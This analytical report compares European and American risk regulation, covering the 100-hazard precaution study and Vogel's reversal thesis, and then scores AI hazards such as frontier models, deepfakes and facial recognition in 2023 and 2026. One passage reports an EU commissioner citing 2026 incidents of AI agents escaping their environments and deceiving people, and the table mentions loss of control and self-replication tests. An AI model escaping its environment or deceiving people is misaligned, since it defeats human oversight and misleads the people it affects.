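# Do national AI rules differ because of assessed risk or political economy?

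## What it means for a rule to follow risk or to follow interests

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that build the most capable AI models and fail to assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The United States has no federal law that imposes the same duty, though American firms are Europe's leading suppliers of such models. Do such differences follow from how governments and scientists judge the risks of AI, or from the interests of industries, politicians and states?

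Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the European duty. It covers the most powerful general-purpose AI models (those usable for many tasks, such as large language models). Their providers must run adversarial tests, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the US Congress, none of several bipartisan safety bills had enough support to pass in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

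The contrast has limits, even though the United States has no binding national duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The White House is also asserting control over who gets access to such models, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that the administration already does some safety testing informally.

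### Risk, hazard, precaution

A hazard is anything that could do harm. A risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Wiener and Rogers (2002) use the words this way in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, as do Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) for AI in the *International AI Safety Report*. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely somebody is to use the model to start an outbreak, and on how many people the outbreak would kill.

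Assessed risk is the probability and size of a harm as official or scientific bodies judge them. It relies on their judgment because nobody can observe the true probability of an event that has never happened. Wiener and Rogers compare lightning with radiation from mobile phones. Both may kill very rarely, but the risk from lightning is well measured, while scientists were unsure whether phones cause brain tumours at all. Catastrophic AI risks, meaning those of mass death or comparable damage from the misuse, malfunction or loss of control of AI, are more like the risk from phones.

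Precaution means regulating a risk early and strictly, before anyone has proven harm. Wiener and Rogers treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how far ahead of the expected harm a rule takes effect and how tightly it restricts the suspected source. That tightness, or stringency, can be judged only by comparison with another jurisdiction's rule on the same risk. A rule can be earlier than another but less stringent, as a mild reporting duty that applies today is when compared with a ban due in five years.

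More precaution does not always make people safer. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to turn away donors who had spent more than six months in Britain during the mad cow disease epidemic, although nobody had documented a case of donated blood transmitting the human form of the disease. The Red Cross expected to lose about 2 percent of its eligible donors. A tighter version proposed in 2001 could have cut the blood supply by 5 to 8 percent, and patients die when hospitals run short. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

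Political economy is how the interests and power of firms, voters, officials and states shape rules. The term does not imply corruption. It applies to a minister who blocks a rule to save jobs in her constituency as much as to a lobbyist.

### One assessment, two rules

Suppose that a government adopts a rule whenever

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the loss that the rule prevents, and C the yearly cost of the rule to the country. The left side is the expected benefit per year.

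Suppose a hazard has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss, and a rule would prevent 20 percent of that loss. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the rule would save an expected $1 billion a year. Country A hosts the companies that develop the technology, and it declines the rule because it would cost the country $3 billion a year. Country B mostly imports the technology, and it adopts the rule because its cost would be only $0.2 billion a year. The two governments decide differently because their costs differ, even though they believe the same risk assessment equally and use the same calculation.

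If A had judged the probability to be 4 percent, the benefit would have been $4 billion and A would have adopted the rule too. Each percentage point of probability adds $1 billion a year to the benefit, so A acts above 3 percent and B above 0.2 percent. If both countries agree on a probability between those thresholds, they will still regulate differently.

| Yearly probability that both accept | Expected benefit | Country A (cost $3bn) | Country B (cost $0.2bn) |
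|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1bn | Declines | Declines |
| 1% | $1bn | Declines | Adopts |
| 4% | $4bn | Adopts | Adopts |

An outsider who sees only the two rulebooks cannot infer the reasons behind them, partly because C combines two kinds of loss. Let F be the profits that A's developers would lose, and S the country's other losses from the rule, such as delayed medical uses or more expensive software. A plain national account counts a dollar of lost profit as one dollar, but in politics it may count for more, because a few firms with a great deal to lose will organise, and millions of people who each gain a little safety mostly will not. If w is the weight that a government gives to those profits, then C = S + w × F.

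A declines the rule because it puts the cost at $3 billion, but it can reach that figure in very different ways. If S is $1.6 billion, F is $1.4 billion and w is 1, the rule really does cost more than it saves, and A is right to decline. If S is $0.2 billion, F is $0.7 billion and w is 4, the government acts as though the rule costs $3 billion when it actually costs $0.9 billion, and the country forgoes a rule worth having.

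Public argument tends to run the two parts together. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for a Washington think tank, begins with compliance costs and possible fines for American companies and goes on to argue that America's lead over China would weaken. The compliance costs belong to F, but a weaker lead, if it came about, would belong to S because it would affect the whole country. A government would need to know how much the costs to firms would weaken that lead, and the firms hold many of the figures. The same argument also casts doubt on Country B, whose rule looks cheap partly because much of the cost falls on A's companies, and B has little reason to count it.

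Interests can also distort p. Roll Call reported that Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity overstated, and also said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The first claim is about p and the second is about C, and a listener cannot tell which persuaded Johnson. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took a graver view and pointed to cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environment and deceived people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and American officials could read about the same incidents.

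Pressure can also push p up. Wiener and Rogers discuss "predation by regulation", in which one part of an industry seeks rules that will raise its competitors' costs. Such a company gains if the hazard sounds worse than it is. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's silence on open-weight models, which anyone may download, has led critics to suspect the AI developer of wanting regulatory protection.

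### What would separate them

The useful cases are those in which either the assessed risk or the interests change and the other does not. If scientists revise their assessment and the rule changes to match, while the industry's stake stays the same, that is evidence that the rule follows risk. If the assessment stays the same but the rule changes after a domestic industry grows, or after an election changes who influences the government, that is evidence that the rule follows interests. The assessment has to come from people who answer to neither the regulator nor the firms. Otherwise, someone may have skewed it before anyone compared it with the rule.

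Europe's ban on rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows give more milk, owed much to farm policy but later gained support from evidence of harm. The European Community banned the hormone for ten years in 1990, although its own veterinary committee had already found no concern for human health. Officials worried about small dairy farms, and the Community already had more milk than it could sell. The FDA approved the hormone in 1993. Up to that point, the European ban seems to have followed interests. But later research showed that rBST gave cows more udder infections and leg disorders, and in 1999 the European Council made the ban permanent on grounds of animal welfare.

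The gap between rule and assessment was more open in the case of growth hormones in beef. A European scientific inquiry cleared three of five hormones but lacked data on the other two. Studies in 1984 and 1985 found that those two posed no significant risk to consumers. The Council of Ministers restricted all five in 1985. The agriculture commissioner, Frans Andriessen, said that "scientific advice is important, but it is not decisive" and gave public opinion as the reason.

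A rule can depart from assessed risk without any industry getting its way. In 1997 the British agriculture ministry estimated that beef sold on the bone had a 5 percent chance of causing one extra human case of mad cow disease per year nationwide, or about one in a billion for each person. The government banned it anyway, even though this hurt British butchers. For years it had assured the public that the disease posed no risk to people, while scientists said they could not rule out a link, and in 1996 it had to report a new human disease that might have come from beef. The government's fear of being wrong again probably explains the ban better than lobbying does.

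Mad cow disease also produced a case close to that of Countries A and B. The United States barred British cattle and some cattle products in 1989, before it had any cases at home, while the EU did not ban British beef exports until 1996. Wiener and Rogers suggest that the Americans may have acted first because it cost them little. Britain moved first on cattle feed, the probable route of infection. It banned protein from ruminants in cattle feed in 1988, while the United States did so formally only in 1997, after a voluntary moratorium. Interests could explain why American regulators acted sooner on imports, where foreign farmers bore the cost, than on feed, where American farmers would. But assessed risk also predicts that Britain would restrict feed first, because Britain had the sick cattle.

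The closest thing to a common assessment of AI risk is the work of Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the United Kingdom. The United States is not listed. The panel endorses no particular policy, so governments can accept the findings and still weigh the costs differently. When two participating governments treat the same hazard differently, it is harder to attribute this to different assessments of risk, although one of them may still be more exposed to the harm.

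### Five hypotheses and a verdict

Wiener and Rogers tried five hypotheses on the transatlantic differences of their day. Each one works on a different part of the model.

- **Tailoring on the merits.** Each side made a reasoned judgement risk by risk, and p, L, r and C differ because populations differ in what they are susceptible to, what they value and what a rule would cost them. The trouble is that neither side had published analysis that would show such reasoning, and some choices looked poor on the merits, the American limits on blood donors among them.
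- **Political systems.** Proportional representation gives Green parties seats in Europe, while American elections shut small parties out, which changes whose losses a government counts. Supporters of this view also say that Ronald Reagan held back American environmental groups. Wiener and Rogers ask why Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl did not do the same to European ones.
- **Risk perceptions.** The public's p displaces the assessors' p, especially after a scandal or when a technology seems unnatural. Yet surveys found Europeans and Americans similarly afraid of nuclear power while their policies differed, and France, which had suffered the most dramatic cases of HIV in donated blood, refused to turn away donors who had been to Britain.
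- **Trade protectionism.** For home producers a rule that keeps out foreign goods has a negative cost. The hormone bans fit, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the European ban on hormone-treated beef in 1997. Gun control and highway speed limits also differ across the Atlantic, though, and no trade rivalry seems to lie behind them.
- **Legal systems.** Where injured people can sue effectively, a rule made in advance adds less protection, so r is smaller. American liability law is generally the stronger of the two. Wiener and Rogers find that legal differences help to explain why Europe endorses precaution as a principle more readily, and that they do less to explain what each side does about a given risk.

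They conclude that none of the five fully explains the pattern, though several together may help explain it. On beef alone, Europe was stricter about hormones and the United States about mad cow disease, which is hard to reconcile with any theory about the general character of either side. They also allow that the pattern may be random.

Four competing explanations of national AI rules come from this list. The first is that rules follow assessed risk. Governments act on the hazards that their assessors judge likely and grave, and where rules differ, the assessments differ too. The interest-based explanation is that a country regulates lightly what its own firms sell or its strategists value, and is more willing to regulate what foreigners make.

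A third explanation is that rules depend on public attitudes and the institutions that carry them into law. *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes*, a review of behavioural research, reports that people in different cultures perceive risks differently, but that researchers had not yet studied these differences systematically. The last explanation is that crises and borrowed laws shape rules one risk at a time, without any general national tendency. It draws on a comparison of a hundred hazards that grew out of Wiener and Rogers's work. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise that comparison as showing occasional and selective precaution on both sides of the Atlantic.

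## How researchers compared precaution across a hundred hazards

Much of the older research on precaution in Europe and the United States generalised about national character from a single field, such as chemicals or safety at work, or from a few famous disputes. Anyone who had studied only hormones in beef, or only mad cow disease, would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compared European and American rules on a random sample of 100 risks in every year from 1970 to 2004. The comparison later became a chapter of *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Sand.

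One idea the researchers set out to test came from David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley. He had argued since 2001 that the United States was more precautionary than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe had been more precautionary since then. This claim, known as the flip-flop hypothesis, is about risks in general, so a few examples on either side cannot settle it.

### A list of things people worry about

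A random sample has to come from a list, and no suitable list existed. Government records would leave out hazards that nobody regulates yet, and a study of precaution needs to include hazards that one side regulates and the other ignores. News coverage would favour famous cases. The team therefore looked for every study of risk perception and every ranking of risks published in Europe or the United States since 1970. They began with well-known works, such as a 1987 ranking by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and followed the citations from there.

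The search produced 403 lists containing 11,992 risks in their original wording. The team dropped 887 risks that concerned other parts of the world, along with entries that no government could sensibly regulate, such as a friend's failure to appreciate a gift. They then merged duplicates, so that "policework" and "being a policeman" both became "police work". That left 2,878 distinct risks. Compiling the list took about a year, and scoring the risks took about another year.

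They drew 100 of these risks at random. Fabry and Garbasso reproduce the sample with its scores. It ranges from formaldehyde, smog and nuclear weapons tests to sake, snowboarding and jewelry. The sample matches the full list fairly well. Hazards at work are the largest group in both, at 17 percent of the sample and 15 percent of the list. The largest difference is in transport, which makes up 13 percent of the sample but 8 percent of the list.

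The researchers drew the sample at random, but from a list skewed toward the United States. They searched only English-language sources, and 7,758 of the original entries concerned the United States alone, against 1,712 for Europe alone. A risk that worried only Italians was unlikely to be listed. Some near-duplicates also remained after the researchers merged similar entries. Four sampled entries on genetic engineering have identical scores, as do three on fairgrounds and theme parks. Europe's policy on genetic engineering therefore counts four times, and the sample contains fewer than 100 independent comparisons.

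### From two rulebooks to one number

For each risk the researchers compiled a dossier of statutes, regulations, court decisions and commentary. Two of them, Denise Kall and Zheng Zhou, then worked separately through the dossiers and judged which side had the stricter rule in each year. The relative precaution score, s, is +1 if Europe's rule was stricter, −1 if the American rule was, and 0 if the two were equal or the scorer could not tell. A confidence weight, c, runs from 0 to 3 and records how sure the scorer was. For one risk in one year,

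weighted score = s × c / 3

Dividing by 3 keeps the result between −1 and +1. Averaging over 35 years gives a score for the risk, and averaging over 100 risks gives an overall score.

If the United States adopts a rule in 1980 and Europe adopts an equivalent one in 1990, the score is −1 in each year from 1980 to 1989 and 0 in all the others, for an average of −0.29. With a confidence weight of 2 throughout, the weighted average is −0.19. The method therefore captures earliness without measuring it separately. If Europe then tightens its rule beyond the American one in 1995, the score is +1 in each of the last ten years, and the unweighted average returns to zero. This reversal produces the same average as equal precaution throughout the period, so it is visible only in the yearly scores.

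The confidence weights make a large difference. On sea level rise, Europe had the stricter policy in all 35 years, so the unweighted score is 1.00. The weighted score is only 0.52, which implies an average confidence of about 1.6 out of 3. Hammitt and colleagues prefer the weighted scores because judgements based on weak evidence count for less.

Kall and Zhou discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus score. Their original scores differed consistently when they had good information on American rules but little on European rules that probably existed. In those cases, one coder scored a tie, while the other scored an American lead and gave it a low weight. As a result, the first coder's scores were on average 0.10 higher, or more favourable to Europe. That difference is more than twice the overall gap the study reported between Europe and America. But both coders' scores moved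 in the same way over time, so the trend in the scores is more trustworthy than their level.

Three coding choices shaped the scores, and the first was whose rules to count. The team wanted to know which populous political body acted first, so they included American states and European countries but left out cities. For the United States, they used federal law unless a state had acted earlier or more strictly. For Europe, they used EU law where it existed and also looked for the strictest country, starting with Germany, Sweden, Britain, France and the Netherlands. A Swedish law could therefore make Europe score as more precautionary even if most Europeans lived without such a rule, and a Californian law could do the same for the United States. The scores compare the most precautionary governments on each side and may be a poor measure of the protection an average resident had.

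The team also counted a rule from the year of its enactment, even if it took effect much later, because they wanted to record who acted first. They ignored enforcement because checking compliance on 100 risks would have taken far too long. As a result, a government that writes strict rules but enforces them gently will look more precautionary than it is. IRGC's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017), a comparison by a risk research centre in Lausanne, found that American limits on nitrogen oxides and fine particles in car exhaust were stricter than Europe's and more vigorously enforced. The scoring method would count the stricter limits but not the stronger enforcement.

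Finally, the coders called a tie when the two sides used different kinds of instruments, such as a ban and a tax, unless they had a solid reason to rank them. Some rules of the same kind were just as hard to rank. Europe set a lower limit for ozone in the air than the United States did, but it let places exceed that limit 26 times a year, while the American rule allowed one breach. Which rule is stricter depends on how ozone levels vary through the year. Poultry rules are also hard to rank, because each side is guarding against a different danger. American producers may wash chicken in chlorine to kill salmonella, while the EU restricts the washing and requires checks for salmonella at the source, as IRGC describes.

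Scoring such cases as ties is reasonable, but it pulls the results towards parity. Missing information has the same effect. The team found no rules on 12 risks, including jogging, rodeo performance and termites in food crops, and scored them as ties in every year. A slightly stricter rule also gets the same score as a far stricter one, so a near-zero average could hide large differences on a few risks.

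### Near parity, with a late drift towards Europe

Over the whole period, the average score was +0.04 with confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither differs significantly from zero. The weighted average has a standard error of about 0.03, so if the scores are sound, the average gap across all the hazards from which the sample was drawn is unlikely to be much above 0.1 points.

The United States was stricter on average for 36 risks and Europe for 31. The weighted mean still leans slightly towards Europe because Europe's leads tended to last longer or rest on firmer evidence. Ten risks, including drink-driving, have weighted scores above +0.6, and only sake has one below −0.6.

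The team sorted the risks into 18 categories. The clearest gap was in alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, where the United States was stricter by 0.56 with weights and 0.79 without, but that category contains only sake, smoking and cannabis. The American lead in recreation was smaller, at 0.13 with weights, and came from eight risks, three of which are the overlapping entries on fairgrounds and theme parks. In pollution, which also has eight risks, the American lead was 0.50 without weights and 0.17 with them, and only the unweighted figure was statistically significant. With 14 categories to test, one or two would probably appear significant by chance at the team's looser threshold. Hammitt and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of variation between broad categories.

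The yearly scores give Vogel some support. From the first five years of the period to the last five, the average score moved towards Europe by 0.06 with weights and 0.12 without. When the stricter side on a risk changes from America to Europe, the score for that risk moves two points, from −1 to +1, so these shifts are equivalent to three and six such changes among 100 risks, respectively. Nearly all the movement came after about 1990. The unweighted score was higher in 2004 than in 1989 at the 10 percent significance level, but the difference in the weighted score was not significant even at that level.

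The team also sorted the risks by their history, using the unweighted scores:

| History of the risk, 1970–2004 | Number of risks | Change per risk | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, then Europe stricter | 9 | +1 | +9 |
| United States stricter, then equal | 7 | +1 | +7 |
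| United States stricter, then Europe stricter | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| Equal, then United States stricter | 11 | −1 | −11 |
| Europe stricter, then equal | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Europe stricter, then United States stricter | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Oscillating or complex | 12 | counted as 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | +11 |

A total of +11 over 100 risks is an average change of 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the yearly scores. The drift towards Europe reflects 21 risks that moved in its direction and 14 that moved the other way. If each of those 35 risks had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. The 33 risks that stayed equal include 12 without information, but the remaining 21 still outnumber the risks in any other single pattern.

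Part of the drift may come from the difficulty of finding old rules. The researchers were based in the United States, and foreign rules from before the internet are especially hard to find. If they missed European rules from the 1970s, they understated how strict Europe was then and exaggerated its later gains on the United States. The confidence weights should correct some of this error, and they halve the drift. Without the weights, the United States is ahead from 1970 until the late 1980s, as Vogel's account requires, but with them Europe is slightly ahead in every year.

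The results for the 1980s are hard to explain under any theory. Both sets of scores moved towards greater relative precaution in the United States, even though Ronald Reagan's administration had little enthusiasm for new environmental and safety rules.

The shift was strongest for risks to nature. On the 45 risks that could harm animals, plants or their surroundings, the weighted score moved towards Europe by 0.19, three times the shift for the whole sample. It moved by 0.07 for risks to human health and 0.05 for risks to safety. The groups overlap, because 39 risks belong to all three, but Vogel found some of his best examples in environmental policy.

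### Vogel's case for a reversal

Vogel made the full case for a reversal in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He judged that a "disproportionate number" of regulations on consumer and environmental risks fitted it, though he allowed for exceptions. He attributed the change to public pressure, political leaders' preferences and new criteria for making rules.

Morag-Levine (2014) explains in *The History of Precaution*, a review of both books, that Vogel's chapters compare earlier American strictness with later European strictness in the same family of risks. In food, the American examples include a 1958 ban on additives that cause cancer and later restrictions on pesticides and on a growth hormone for cattle. The European examples are restrictions on genetically modified crops and on beef hormones. In chemicals, Vogel contrasts the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 with REACH,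 the EU's much broader chemicals law of 2006. In an online essay for The Regulatory Review, he adds European bans on hazardous materials in electronics and on the plastic ingredient BPA in baby bottles.

These contrasts are real. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, from most aerosol cans in 1978. Between 1974 and 1985, its consumption of the two main gases fell by about 45 percent, while Europe's rose by 10 percent, according to Fabry and Garbasso. Europe later took much stronger action than the United States on climate change. *The Reality of Precaution* accepts most of Vogel's individual judgements. Both books find that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. They disagree about only one of the cases they both cover, mad cow disease.

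The disagreement is over what such cases can prove, because the choice of cases can determine the conclusion. With cars, for example, Europe has been stricter about carbon dioxide emissions, while the United States has been stricter about lead, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Europe was unable to mandate lead-free petrol until 1989. Vogel's chapter on air pollution compares early American exhaust limits with later European climate policy and finds a reversal in which side was stricter. An author could just as accurately compare early American action on lead with later American limits on diesel fumes and find that the United States remained stricter.

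Vogel did not choose his cases by a procedure that would rule out this problem. His examples show that by 2012 Europe had overtaken the United States in strictness on several prominent risks, but they cannot show how common such changes were.

### Five risks in a hundred

In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published a symposium on the two books. In their contribution, *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied to Vogel and five reviewers. They compared scholars who generalise from a few cases to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and take it for the whole. They pointed out that only five of the 100 risks in the random sample showed the flip-flop pattern.

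The figure is correct but too narrow a test of Vogel's claim. It counts only the risks on which the United States was stricter at first and Europe was stricter by the end, and Vogel did not say that every risk would follow this pattern. Morag-Levine notes that he applies the term "flip-flop" literally only where the United States had acted strictly in the 1970s and 1980s. Neither side had strict rules on climate change or genetically modified food in those years, so Europe's later strictness could not be a literal reversal. Vogel's general account also fits risks on which the two sides started out equally strict and Europe became stricter, and risks on which Europe caught up with the United States.

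The better comparison is therefore between the 21 risks that moved towards Europe and the 14 that moved towards the United States. Wiener and colleagues write that "almost as many cases" moved towards the United States as towards Europe, which is generous, since 50% more moved towards Europe. Still, 21 of 100 risks is far from a general reversal, and for 53 there was no change in which side was stricter.

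Vogel also objected that the sample included risks he never meant to discuss. He had limited his book to health, safety and environmental risks "caused by business" because he thought these have their own political dynamics. That excludes speed limits, teenage drinking, smoking in public and terrorism, and the United States was stricter on several of these. It also excludes the American limits on blood donors, which he did not count as a response to a risk from business.

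Rules that cost companies money meet organised opposition, so a study of how politicians deal with that opposition may reasonably leave out burglary and snowboarding. But the limit is hard to apply consistently. Companies make and sell the cigarettes that people smoke in public. The blood donor rule dealt with a disease that spread through farms and feed producers, and blood banks and hospitals have to carry it out.

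Wiener and colleagues also applied Vogel's limit to their own data. By a preliminary count, business directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of the 100 risks. These included all five flip-flops, so the share rose only from 5 percent to about 6. This counters the suggestion that irrelevant risks had hidden a common pattern of literal reversals. It does not settle whether business risks shifted towards greater European precaution more than others did, because the reply does not report how many of the 21 and the 14 were business risks. The nine risks in food and agriculture, a category central to Vogel's argument, give him little support because they followed seven different patterns, only one of which was the flip-flop.

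IRGC later compared food, cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, four industries that matter to consumers and to transatlantic trade. The European Parliament's trade committee had commissioned the original study. IRGC also found that neither side was consistently stricter. In food, Europe was stricter on genetic modification, hormones and antibiotics for farm animals, while the United States was stricter on trans fats, unpasteurised dairy products and choking hazards. Drug licensing was converging. Businesses create all these risks, so the findings count against a general European lead even among the kinds of risk Vogel considered. But IRGC chose the industries for their relevance and mostly compared levels of strictness, so its findings are weaker evidence about the number of risks on which the stricter side changed.

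### Should a roller coaster count as much as the climate?

The random sample gives every risk the same weight. Chlorofluorocarbons and chewing gum would count equally if both were sampled, and a side that was strict on deadly risks and lax on trivial ones could score the same as a side that did the reverse. Hammitt and colleagues noted this in the original paper, and Vogel took up the point in his symposium reply, *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013). According to the Duke researchers, he suggested that a sample weighted by importance would show a larger shift towards Europe.

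They answered that the 5 or 6 percent of risks that shifted to Europe would have to be many times as important as all the others, which they thought highly implausible. This is a weak argument, because quite ordinary differences in importance could make the slight shift towards Europe much larger or reverse it. Risks that never moved dilute the shift, but its direction depends only on the 21 risks that moved towards Europe and the 14 that moved towards the United States. If each of the 21 counts three times as much as any other risk, the change of 0.11 becomes 0.44. If each of the 14 counts three times as much instead, it becomes −0.15, a shift towards the United States.

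The comparison then depends on how importance is measured. If it is measured by lives lost, the Duke researchers have a good reply. They name tobacco and fine-particle air pollution as arguably the deadliest risks in either book, and the United States has been stricter than Europe on both since 1990. Europe is stricter on climate change, which could eventually outweigh them.

Vogel's own definition also included the cost of a regulation and its political salience. Both would probably help his case, but they are poor weights. A strict rule usually costs more and provokes more argument than a lenient one, so a risk would gain weight partly because somebody had regulated it strictly. Weighting by expected deaths or damage would avoid that circularity, but nobody in the exchange calculated them for the 100 risks.

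Some reviewers preferred Vogel's account for other reasons. The Duke researchers reported that the sociologist Adam Burgess granted that their book had the better evidence but was still "inclined to side with Vogel's approach" because it captured the character of European precaution. He and Bill Durodié both complained that the Duke book focused on details and missed the larger picture. Jane Winn, a law professor, said Vogel's account matched her experience of living in Europe and her research on electronic commerce, though she called her own view "impressionistic". Maria Weimer, by contrast, commended the Duke book's random sample.

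Burgess reasonably argued that precaution in Europe is often symbolic and a matter of identity. Europeans may think of themselves as cautious because of two or three major public disputes, regardless of how strictly they regulate less publicized hazards such as stone quarries. That would help explain why the idea of a reversal caught on. But Vogel's claim was about the strictness of regulations, and impressions of European identity are not evidence for it. The sample provides much better evidence on that question, even though its scoring is crude.

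Morag-Levine raises a different objection to both books. They measure how early and how strictly governments act, but many transatlantic disputes were about whether a government may act at all while the science is uncertain. The EU invoked the precautionary principle at the World Trade Organization to defend rules it had already chosen to make. In 2003 John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House, called the principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". The scoring method doesn't capture this disagreement, because a government that lacks the legal power to regulate an uncertain risk gets the same score as one that has the power but declines to use it.

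### A description still waiting for an explanation

The Duke researchers read their results as selective precaution, with each side strict on some risks and lax on others and no general national tendency. The scores fit that description well but do not explain the pattern. Hammitt and colleagues tested no causes themselves and suggested that later studies could try to explain it. In the 2013 reply, the group attributed the pattern to the crises, institutions and people involved in each risk, but they based that judgement on their case studies.

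They also said that they and their collaborators were studying a smaller representative sample of 30 risks in more depth, combining statistics with detailed case histories to test competing explanations. The results do not seem to have appeared. When IRGC summarised the research in 2017, the newest work it cited on the random sample was the 2013 reply. IRGC also described the findings as running from 1970 to the present, but the scores stop in 2004. The scores therefore miss the EU's chemicals law, which Vogel considered one of his strongest examples, and everything either side has done since.

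To show whether rules follow risk or interests, a researcher would need independent risk assessments and the costs to domestic producers for every year, not just scores for more years. The team did not record when evidence about each hazard emerged. If Europe regulated a chemical ten years before the United States did, European officials may have responded faster to the same studies or had studies that the Americans lacked, or the American delay may have protected a large domestic manufacturer. The scores would be identical in all three cases.

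## AI rules scored by the same method

The scores for the hundred hazards stop in 2004, before any government had a general law on AI. But the method requires only two sets of rules and a date, so it also works for newer risks. This section uses it to compare Europe with the United States on twelve AI hazards at the end of 2023 and in December 2026.

This exercise is the report's own illustration and is much less rigorous than the original study. One person chose and scored all the hazards, without a second coder. That person checked the EU's 2026 amendments and the two main federal orders against the official texts, but relied on summaries and general legal knowledge for most state and member-state laws, so many of the confidence weights are low.

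Choosing the hazards by hand can also bias the result. This list includes social scoring because the EU banned it, and foreign acquisition of AI technology because US officials worry about China. A proper study would draw its hazards at random from a broad list. The obvious candidate is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers more than a thousand risks from published classifications and sorts them into seven domains. Researchers would clean the list, draw a hundred or so risks and have two coders score them, as the original team did.

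The repository has its own slant because its entries come largely from researchers' taxonomies, which probably cover model failures better than they cover the worries of parents or defence ministries. A careful team would add risks from opinion surveys and incident reports before drawing the sample.

"Europe" here means the EU and its member states, so it excludes Britain, which the original study included. The other conventions are the same as in that study. The strictest US state or EU member country counts, and a law counts from its enactment. A score of +1 means Europe is stricter, and −1 means the United States is.

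### The end of 2023

European negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, but the Act did not become law until 2024. Europe's scores for 2023 are therefore based on older laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016.

The United States had just acted on the most capable models. Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November, required the Commerce Department to impose reporting duties within 90 days. The duties would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers would have to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

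The number in brackets after each score is the confidence weight, from 0 to 3.

| Hazard | Europe, end of 2023 | United States, end of 2023 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control of frontier models | None in law | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | −1 (2) | Only the US had ordered a binding duty |
| Hiring discrimination | GDPR, Article 22 (2016) | Civil Rights Act (1964); Illinois video-interview law (2019) | +1 (1) | Europe restricts fully automated decisions, but American lawsuits are a real deterrent |
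| Live facial recognition by police | Police data directive (2016) | Vermont moratorium (2020) | −1 (2) | Vermont forbids nearly all use; the directive allows what is strictly necessary |
| Social scoring | No specific rule | No specific rule | 0 (1) | Tie |
| Election deepfakes | Digital Services Act (2022) | Texas criminal ban (2019) | −1 (2) | Europe asks large platforms to manage the risk; Texas punishes the maker |
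| Sexual deepfakes | General privacy and criminal law | Virginia criminal ban (2019) | −1 (2) | Several states had specific offences |
| Chatbots and minors | GDPR (2016); Italian order against the companion app Replika (2023) | Children's online privacy law (1998) | +1 (1) | An Italian regulator had acted against a chatbot, partly to protect minors |
| Unlabelled AI content | None | California bot-disclosure law (2018) | 0 (1) | The Californian law covers bots, not generated content |
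| Medical AI | Medical Device Regulation (2017) | FDA device review (1976) | 0 (2) | Both review riskier software before sale |
| Self-driving cars | EU type approval (2022) | California permits (2012 law) | +1 (2) | Europe approves the vehicle before sale; American makers certify their own |
| Military AI | None at EU level | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | −1 (1) | The US requires senior review of autonomous weapons, but officials can waive it |
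| Foreign acquisition of AI technology | Investment screening framework (2019) | Investment review law (2018); chip export controls (2022) | −1 (3) | Washington can block deals and shipments; Brussels mainly coordinates national reviews |

The United States led on six hazards and Europe on three. Half of the American leads came from states.

### What changed by December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, requires labels on some AI output and regulates general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and real-time facial recognition by police in public places. The ban on facial recognition has exceptions, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Software that sorts job applications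 is a high-risk use, so its makers must manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start date for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

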